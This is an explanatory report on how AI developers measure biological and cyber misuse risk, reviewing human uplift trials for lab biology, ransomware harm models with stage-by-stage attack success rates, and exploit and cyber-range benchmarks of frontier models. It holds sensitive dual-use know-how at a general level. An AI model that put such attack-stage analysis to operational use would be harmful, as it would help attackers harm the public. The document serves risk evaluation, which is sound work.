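The institute also allows different study designs. Researchers can give people a goal and let them find their own method, or give them a protocol with deliberate errors to find and fix. They can test individuals or teams of two or three. If they have only a few hours to test work that normally takes weeks, they should make the task smaller.

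### Why a small study can miss a large effect

Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory task without Heron and two succeed (10%). Another 20 attempt it with Heron and five succeed (25%). The difference is 15 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is roughly

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.23

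or from −8 to +38 points. Because this range includes zero, the developer can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference. But the data also fit a model that raises the success rate from 10% to nearly 50%. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would shrink to between 8 and 22 points.

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. If Heron's true effect were 15 points, a study with 20 people in each group would miss it about three times in four.

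Ruling out an effect takes many people. Suppose the developer would consider a ten-point increase in the success rate dangerous, and that 10% of people succeed with or without Heron. The developer would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval for the increase falls below ten points. If a five-point increase were dangerous, the developer would need about 560 per group.

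The institute asks for samples large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes", which requires the developer to show that a dangerous effect is unlikely. If a developer only checks for a statistically significant difference, its model passes unless the study detects one, so a smaller study makes the model more likely to pass. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state clearly what their studies are too small to show.

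### The two studies that the institute cites

The institute cites two planning studies from early 2024. The first is RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In its main comparison, 12 teams of three people had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. RAND also ran three teams with other kinds of members.

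RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance 64% of the time. Teams using one model did slightly worse than the control teams, and teams using the other did slightly better.

RAND gave its teams a more realistic amount of time than most later planning studies did, but comparing eight teams with a model to four without is a very weak test. It could reliably detect only an effect of nearly two standard deviations, which would put the average team with a model ahead of about 97% of teams without one. The models also date from the summer of 2023. RAND used public versions, which sometimes refused to help, so the result depends partly on the models' safeguards.

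The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that would answer questions the public version refused. Participants worked through tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of ten.

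| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI did not find these gains statistically significant. The main criticism is again the study's size, since each comparison had about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without. Assuming, for illustration, that the experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, a study of this size would miss a true gain of 0.88 points about two times in three. The GPT-4 groups scored higher in all four cases, so the study is better read as weak evidence of a small benefit than as evidence of none.

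### Newer studies on a computer

By 2026, models were helping novices answer biology questions much better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. It used eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with the models divided by the odds without them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the study was easily large enough to show a benefit.

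On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the expert average. But the novices generally scored lower than the models did alone, presumably because some asked poor questions or rejected good advice. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps an inexperienced user.

Developers also run their own trials and publish the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without, a statistically significant difference, but graders judged none of the plans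 fully viable.

A small trial can detect an effect this large, although the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. These trials also involve people with advanced training, one of the attacker profiles in Appendix D. But the biologists wrote protocols without carrying them out, so the trials can't show how many would have worked.

### A proposal for fixed thresholds

Planning studies are hard to compare because they define novices, attacks and success differently. Gupta and colleagues propose that developers settle these definitions before a study begins, using what they call Threshold Exceedance Criteria. For biology, participants must have taken at least one relevant college-level course but not completed a degree in the field. The attack scenarios must aim for at least 100 casualties. Experts grade each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing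 which group wrote it.

The proposal separates two ways a model might help, and real attackers might use either. *Generative uplift* is the improvement when people use a model to write a plan from scratch, and *revisionist uplift* is the improvement when they use it to revise a plan they already have.

For generative uplift, Gupta and colleagues compare people who planned with a model to people who planned without one, which meets the institute's requirement for a control group. For revisionist uplift, they compare the plans that one group wrote without a model on the first day to the versions the same group revised with a model on the second. No group spends a second day revising without a model, so the measured uplift includes any improvement people would have made anyway with another day's work.

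The decision rule is also too lenient. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They did not confirm material uplift for biological attacks, but that does not show that the model gave little help with them. To meet the institute's requirement, a developer would also have to report the largest biological effect that the data did not rule out.

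Setting the criteria in advance still helps, because it stops a developer from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the results.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

Laboratory trials are much rarer. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory biology. Their task, which takes about three days, was to insert DNA into bacteria to make them produce a particular protein. Five participants could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

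| Participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Made the protein, as confirmed by a chemical test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These figures are consistent with either a large benefit or no benefit. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large about half the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show how novices would do without that help.

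The researchers also learned from watching the participants. In an early version of the study, volunteers could talk to a ChatGPT model by voice and video, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people and conditions vary too much. They prefer to record in detail where a model helps and where it misleads. This is a good way to learn how uplift works, and perhaps which safeguards would prevent it. But it can't replace a large trial when a developer must decide whether a model is safe to release, because a study of ten people cannot rule out a worrying effect, even if researchers observe them closely.

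They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because if most of the control group succeeds, the model has little room to help. The next trial had the opposite problem.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The paper calls it the largest and longest of its kind. It had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well.

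The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The study used the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. It added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end.

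Before the trial, the researchers had planned for a large effect, and outside forecasters expected one too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
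| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. The METR author helped run the trial.

The trial met most of the institute's requirements. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the researchers blocked messaging apps for everyone and AI tools for the control group. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers formed the groups.

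The study fell short in other ways. The researchers relied on a survey to measure experience in biology, though they also tested reasoning and, in the first task, basic skill with a pipette. The study had no group of experts, so it doesn't show how many trained biologists would have finished under the same conditions. Half of the participants came from biological fields, and most were undergraduates, who may differ from a lone attacker in ability and motivation.

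The trial's main weakness was that so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Larger effects are less plausible, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten points worse with the models to seven points better. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise novices' success rate on the whole sequence by 15 points in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled that rate.

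Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

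These findings support the institute's advice to measure more than completion. The institute also recommends looking at the best performers, but doing so here gives no further reason for concern, since five people finished the core tasks without models and four finished with them.

### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that the novices lacked practical know-how, often called *tacit knowledge*. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one.

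But the trial also gives reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the control group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on attackers' inexperience.

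The models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method before joining the pieces in the laboratory. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a language model should have been able to help.

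In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who had access to models and requested materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. That made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By their count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, which left only 29 with a chance of succeeding.

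The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. It would have been 21% if all 56 had had a workable plan. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, but it still suggests that bad advice accounted for much of the failure.

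This matters because developers can correct bad advice much faster than novices can acquire laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future studies to find more uplift. The Active Site study tested models that are now several generations old, so a developer should not use its result as evidence that a current model is safe.

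### Keeping up with the models

METR says companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. A developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for an eight-week trial. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests in between are reliable. It says this makes sense only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

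Trials also need to include people with different levels of expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, and that how much users benefit may depend on what they already know. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested how much models help trained biologists. METR expects such trials to be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

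Even a well-run trial can overstate or understate the risk. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, and its participants did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process, so the results could overstate what novices would achieve on their own. But a real attacker might practise with the models for much longer, or use specialised software built around them after release.

Researchers are trying to make these studies easier to repeat and compare. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials and found methodological problems throughout the process. They describe solutions such as version tracking and shared libraries of tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 guidelines, drawing on fields such as medicine and economics.

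The institute also suggests getting more out of each trial by finding the abilities that affected the results and building automated benchmarks around them. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend much the same. The DNA task would be a good place to start. A developer could give each new model the questions that the Active Site novices asked, including the badly worded ones, and check whether its advice would have led them to the right pieces and method.

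## How does the guidance estimate the harm from cyber misuse?

Unlike biological attacks, which are rare, criminal attacks on computers happen every day. The FBI received more than a million complaints about online crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

For everyday cybercrime, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests in Appendix E that a developer estimate how much harm a type of crime causes now, then how much its model would increase that harm. This avoids having to multiply likelihood by impact, the usual way to calculate a risk, for a huge number of separate events, with and without the model. The institute keeps the usual method for rare disasters.

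### Three ways to increase the harm

The institute describes three ways in which a model could help attackers do more damage:

- *Automation* means more attacks per attacker. A model might gather public information about a target or adapt malicious software to it, which takes people a lot of time.
- *Attainment* means that more attacks succeed. A model might write phishing emails tailored to each victim, or find software flaws that nobody else knows about, which are expensive to buy.
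- *Accessibility* means more attackers. A model might coach people with no expertise through each stage of an attack.

The institute gives a worked example only for automation. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each attack, 20 of them gathering information about the target. If Heron takes over that task completely, an attack takes 80 hours, so the gang can make five attacks in the 400 hours that it used to need for four. In general, if a model automates a share *f* of the work, the number of attacks is multiplied by

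1 / (1 − *f*)

For *f* = 0.2, this gives a harm of 1.25 times the baseline, so the added risk is 0.25 times the baseline. If attacks of this kind now cost $1 billion a year, Heron would add $250 million a year.

| Share of work automated | Number of attacks | Added risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 × baseline | 0.25 × baseline |
| 50% | 2 × baseline | 1 × baseline |
| 80% | 5 × baseline | 4 × baseline |

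Automating the last parts of the work increases the number of attacks most. Going from 80% to 90% automation would double the number again, to ten times the baseline, because only the remaining human work limits how many attacks the gang can carry out.

The example assumes what the institute calls "perfect efficiency", meaning that the model's work takes none of the gang's time and the gang uses all the time it saves to carry out more attacks. If the gang still needed five hours to check Heron's research, an attack would take 85 hours and the number of attacks would rise by only 18%.

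The same reasoning can cover all three routes at once, though this extension is not NIST's. Suppose Heron lets each attacker make 1.25 times as many attempts, raises the success rate to 1.2 times its present level, and brings in 1.1 times as many attackers. The new level of harm is

1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 × baseline = 1.65 × baseline

The added risk is 65% of the baseline, more than the 55% that a developer would get by adding the three increases. This estimate assumes that the new attackers succeed as often as the existing ones. If they succeed half as often, the total risk falls from 1.65 to about 1.58 times the baseline. The estimate also assumes that a successful attack does the same damage as before, which would be wrong if Heron let a gang move from attacking small clinics to attacking large hospitals.

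### When cheaper attacks attract more attackers

The institute warns that even the effect of automation is unlikely to be linear. The increase could be smaller than the formula predicts because attackers have already picked the easiest targets, and each additional target is harder to break into. It could be larger because cheaper attacks appeal to more people. The institute advises developers to correct for these effects or use a model that includes them, but doesn't explain how.

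Attackers' costs are a good place to start. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs a gang $10,000, including $6,000 to find a way in, and brings in $7,000 on average. A sensible gang wouldn't attempt it. If Heron cuts the $6,000 to $1,000, the attack costs $5,000 and earns a $2,000 profit. The number of attacks then rises from zero to as many as the gangs can carry out, whereas it would only double if gangs were limited only by their budgets.

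Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a framework around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for previously demanding stages of an attack. They propose tracking these requirements much as statisticians track inflation, using a "basket" of typical attacks instead of groceries.

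The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven types of attack to assess. For each type, they used incident data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. They then chose tests for the skills those stages require. These tests could measure how much time a model saves, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. The goal is to give each model a "cost differential score".

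This could help a developer estimate the 20% in NIST's example, for which NIST gives no basis. But the framework doesn't estimate how many more attacks would result from lower costs, or how much harm they would do. For that, a developer would also need to know how much attackers earn and how many targets are just short of being profitable to attack.

### Rare disasters

Scaling a baseline works badly for events that happen once a decade, since last year's losses may be zero. For these, the institute suggests

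added risk = impact × (likelihood with the model − likelihood without it)

Worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, caused several of the costliest cyberattacks in history. As an example with invented figures, suppose a bad worm would cost $10 billion and Heron raises the chance of one from 1% to 1.5% a year. The added risk is an expected loss of $10 billion × 0.005, or $50 million a year.

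If Heron would also make the worm more damaging, the developer has to subtract the expected loss without the model from the expected loss with it. If the model raised the loss from $10 billion to $12 billion, the added risk would be 0.015 × $12 billion − 0.01 × $10 billion, or $80 million.

An average like this can make a disaster look minor. The $50 million average is about 0.24% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but the worm would cost nearly half as much as all those losses combined. A developer should therefore report the likelihood and the impact separately, as well as the result of multiplying them.

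The likelihoods have to come mostly from experts or past cases. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by GovAI, gives examples of such estimates. It asked experts how the danger would change if AI with the relevant capability became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the underlying evidence was patchy.

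These estimates are for a world where many people have the capability, so a developer can't assume that its own model would cause the whole increase.

### How much harm is there now?

The estimated added risk is proportional to the baseline, so if the true baseline is ten times the estimate, the true added risk is also ten times its estimate.

The error could be larger for ransomware. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint, according to Security Point Break (2026). The FBI says these losses are often understated because many victims leave out downtime, lost business and repairs. A detailed estimate by researchers, discussed below, puts the cost of a successful attack on a small or medium-sized company at about $815,000. If every complaint represented a loss of that size, the total would be $2.9 billion,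 some 90 times the reported figure. That is probably too high, since some complaints will concern smaller or failed attacks, but many victims never complain to the FBI. A 25% increase would add $8 million to the reported losses, or over $700 million to the higher estimate.

The institute recommends counting the cost of defences and indirect losses such as lost customers. It recognises that some harms, such as damage to national security or loss of privacy, are hard to express in dollars. Developers can roughly value these harms by what companies and governments pay to prevent them, or measure them in other units. But spending on prevention is a poor guide if people underestimate the danger, so I would prefer to see other measures alongside any dollar figure, such as the number of people whose medical records were stolen.

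Today's baseline also includes harm from existing AI. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI-related scams, which accounted for 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). If an older model has already automated the 20% of work in NIST's example, a new model that automates the same 20% adds no harm beyond this baseline.

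A developer also can't easily check its estimate afterwards. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025. If they rise by a similar amount in the year after Heron's release, nobody will be able to tell from the total whether Heron caused the increase.

When data are missing or inconsistent, the institute suggests combining independent estimates from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants, and argues that early models of AI risk will also have to rely heavily on them.

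### A detailed model of ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), by the non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators, is the most thorough attempt so far at this kind of calculation. It models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The first three correspond to accessibility, automation and attainment in NIST's list, which lacks the fourth.

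One of the nine models covers ransomware gangs of about ten professionals who attack small and medium-sized companies. The baseline assumes that AI gives the gangs no significant help:

| Factor | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Annual damage | about $102 million |

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 85% of finding its way around the network and 65% of spreading through it. It then has a 90% chance of collecting the data, 90% of keeping control of its software, 85% of getting the data out and 80% of locking the files. If AI raised only the chance of running the code, from 50% to 60%, the chance of a successful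 attack would rise by a fifth, to about 7.7%.

The estimated damage consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure is the average payment, estimated at $550,000, multiplied by the share of victims who pay, about 30%. Other sources give very different ransom figures. One security company reported an average payment of $2.73 million in 2024, and another found that the average halved in one year.

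To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to one of two hacking benchmarks. They described a benchmark task to experts and asked, for example, how many gangs would make such attacks if AI could solve that task and all easier ones. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them, and revised them. Because this takes weeks or months, the researchers did it only for the ransomware model above. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They then drew random values from the estimated ranges many times to produce a range for the total.

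The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared with the human experts'. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of annual damage ranged from $9 million (5th percentile) to $1.7 billion (95th percentile). With AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

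With a range this wide, a developer could justify almost any decision about Heron. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Some of the estimates were also odd. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without realizing it was lower. In two of the nine models, the best AI of the time seemed to reduce the total harm. The researchers think this is partly because the simulated experts believed AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most damaging possibilities and so lowered the average.

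The comparisons between factors are more useful, though they also depend mostly on simulated experts. No single factor drove the increase across the nine models, and the number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought a lack of infrastructure and the risk of being caught would hold gangs back. If they were right, it may not be enough for a developer to measure only automation, the one route for which NIST gives a worked example.

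The models also leave out safeguards, because the researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI. The researchers suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets access. If only one gang in four could get past Heron's safeguards, for instance, an increase of $100 million would shrink to $25 million. A developer could estimate that chance from its red-team results, though these are uncertain.

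Even with such wide ranges, writing the model down lets a critic who thinks the total is too low say which number is wrong, perhaps the ten gangs or the 50% chance of running code. The institute asks developers to publish their methods, data sources and open questions for the same reason. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using similar networks of linked probabilities to decide how much risk is too much, with phishing as its case study.

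### When there is nothing to scale

Multiplying a baseline of zero gives zero, however capable the model is. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Nobody has recorded such attacks, so there is no count of attackers or attempts to multiply. A developer would have to estimate the number of attacks directly or treat the scenario as a rare disaster.

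NIST's formula for automation also fails at the other extreme, when a model does all the work, because *f* is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. In that case, something other than the attackers' time must limit the number of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has this problem in its own model of harm, which also treats extra attacks as a fraction of the baseline. It acknowledges that once AI runs attacks by itself at machine speed, their number may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are, in which case its estimates would be too low. But it also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, such as finding and patching flaws, and this omission pushes its estimates up.

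If a model can carry out whole attacks alone, a developer would do better to start the estimate from whatever still limits the number of attacks. That could be the cost of running the model, the number of computers with a flaw it can exploit, or the time defenders take to fix the flaw.

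## How should cyber capabilities be tested, and what do recent tests show?

Testers can often let a model attack real vulnerable software, because they can copy the program onto an isolated computer and delete it afterwards. In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this *direct measurement*. Laboratory studies of biological risk, by contrast, need a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. The institute also recommends *performance comparisons* with other models or human experts, which help to establish marginal risk.

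### Attacking realistic systems

To measure a model's cyber capabilities directly, a developer can collect open-source programs with known security flaws, or add flaws to sound programs, and count how many the model finds. To test later stages of an attack, it can build a *cyber range*, a simulated network of computers, and see whether the model can move from machine to machine, keep its access, or get past common defences.

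A computer can grade many of these tests. If the testers know where the flaws are, they can check the model's answers against a list of them. They can also hide secret text, called a flag, on the target system, and count the test as passed if the model submits the flag within a set number of messages.

This works less well for social engineering (tricking people), because a realistic test needs people to trick. Another option is to have an expert attempt a real cyber task with the model's help, which can show what a skilled attacker might gain from Heron. But if one expert does better with Heron than another does with a different model, the first expert may just be more skilled. The institute therefore considers such trials useful for exploring risks and less suitable for comparing models.

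### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In capture-the-flag competitions, students or security professionals solve puzzles to find hidden flags. Each puzzle is a small, self-contained problem, such as a short program with a deliberate flaw. Many AI benchmarks reuse these puzzles because they are easy to grade and require some of the same skills as breaking into real software.

A score on such puzzles does not directly measure the ability to carry out real attacks. The programs are smaller and simpler than real ones, and their designers meant them to be solvable and entertaining. Contestants also know there is something to find, whereas someone who searches a bank's payment software for a month may find nothing because it has no flaw they could use. So Heron could solve 60% of the puzzles in a benchmark and still fail against every real system its developer is worried about.

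Puzzles can support more limited conclusions. If Heron does worse on them than public models, it is probably not much better than those models at finding real flaws. If it fails puzzles that experts solve in an hour, it probably can't do real work that takes experts weeks.

Both conclusions assume that puzzles and real software are difficult for similar reasons. The institute advises developers to check this with several independent experts. The check matters because, as NIST found with science questions, people's difficulty ratings can poorly predict which tasks are hard for models. A model might miss the trick in a puzzle but search a large program for a common mistake for longer than any person would.

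The flag is only a scoring method. Testers can also hide one in a realistic network, so readers cannot tell from the label "capture-the-flag test" how realistic a test is.

### Designing a useful test

The institute recommends considering the breadth and depth of a set of tests. Breadth means covering the variety of real tasks. A model that is good at finding errors in how programs use memory may be bad at finding design flaws in a login system, so testing it on only one kind of flaw provides little evidence of how well it finds the other.

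Depth means that the tasks range widely in difficulty and that even the best models have room to improve. Testers can add levels of difficulty by varying the hints. They could tell Heron which file contains a flaw, only which program contains it, or nothing. Timing human experts on the same tasks also helps show which are harder.

Scores depend heavily on the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. The institute suggests trying scaffolds on a separate development set, much like the tuning set the International Network recommends. As in biology, the model should have the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, which lets programmers pause a program and inspect it. Testers can read transcripts of earlier runs to see which tools the model looked for, then install them and tell the model they are available.

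Attackers and security researchers will keep improving scaffolds after a model is released. The institute recommends estimating how much these improvements could raise the model's performance, and using a larger estimate if the model is so unusual that existing scaffolds may not suit it.

Developers should also consider recording how much computing each test uses, because a score is hard to interpret without it. More computing can raise a score by letting the model produce longer reasoning, use its tools more often, or make more attempts. Extra attempts help most when success is easy to verify, as it is for someone trying to break into a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limits on computing changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving.

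### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, has published several evaluations of Chinese models since the second draft. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American models, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also scored below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on cyber tasks that models carry out as agents. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

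For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, the agency compared a new Chinese open-weight model with three American ones.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 39.3% | 21.4% |

CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The model's score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing V8 to running code of the attacker's choice.

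GPT-5.5 did best on the puzzles, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on the real flaws, so a developer that used only puzzles would have missed Mythos Preview's lead. ExploitBench is also limited because all its flaws are in one piece of software and the patch for each gives the model a large hint. A high score is good evidence that a model can exploit a known flaw in a browser, but much weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one or attack a hospital's login system.

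CAISI also combines its benchmarks into a single cyber score. Every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

British tests had similar results. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. It estimated that recent open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

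The two governments then tested another Chinese model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so a gap of two or three points between reports means little.)

Kimi K3's average score of 32% came entirely from less serious milestones. It never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. An attacker who wants to take over a computer cares mostly about that outcome, so a developer should report it separately.

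### Attacks on a simulated company

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. One of the American models completed the whole attack in six of its ten attempts, another in seven of ten, and Kimi K3 in one of ten.

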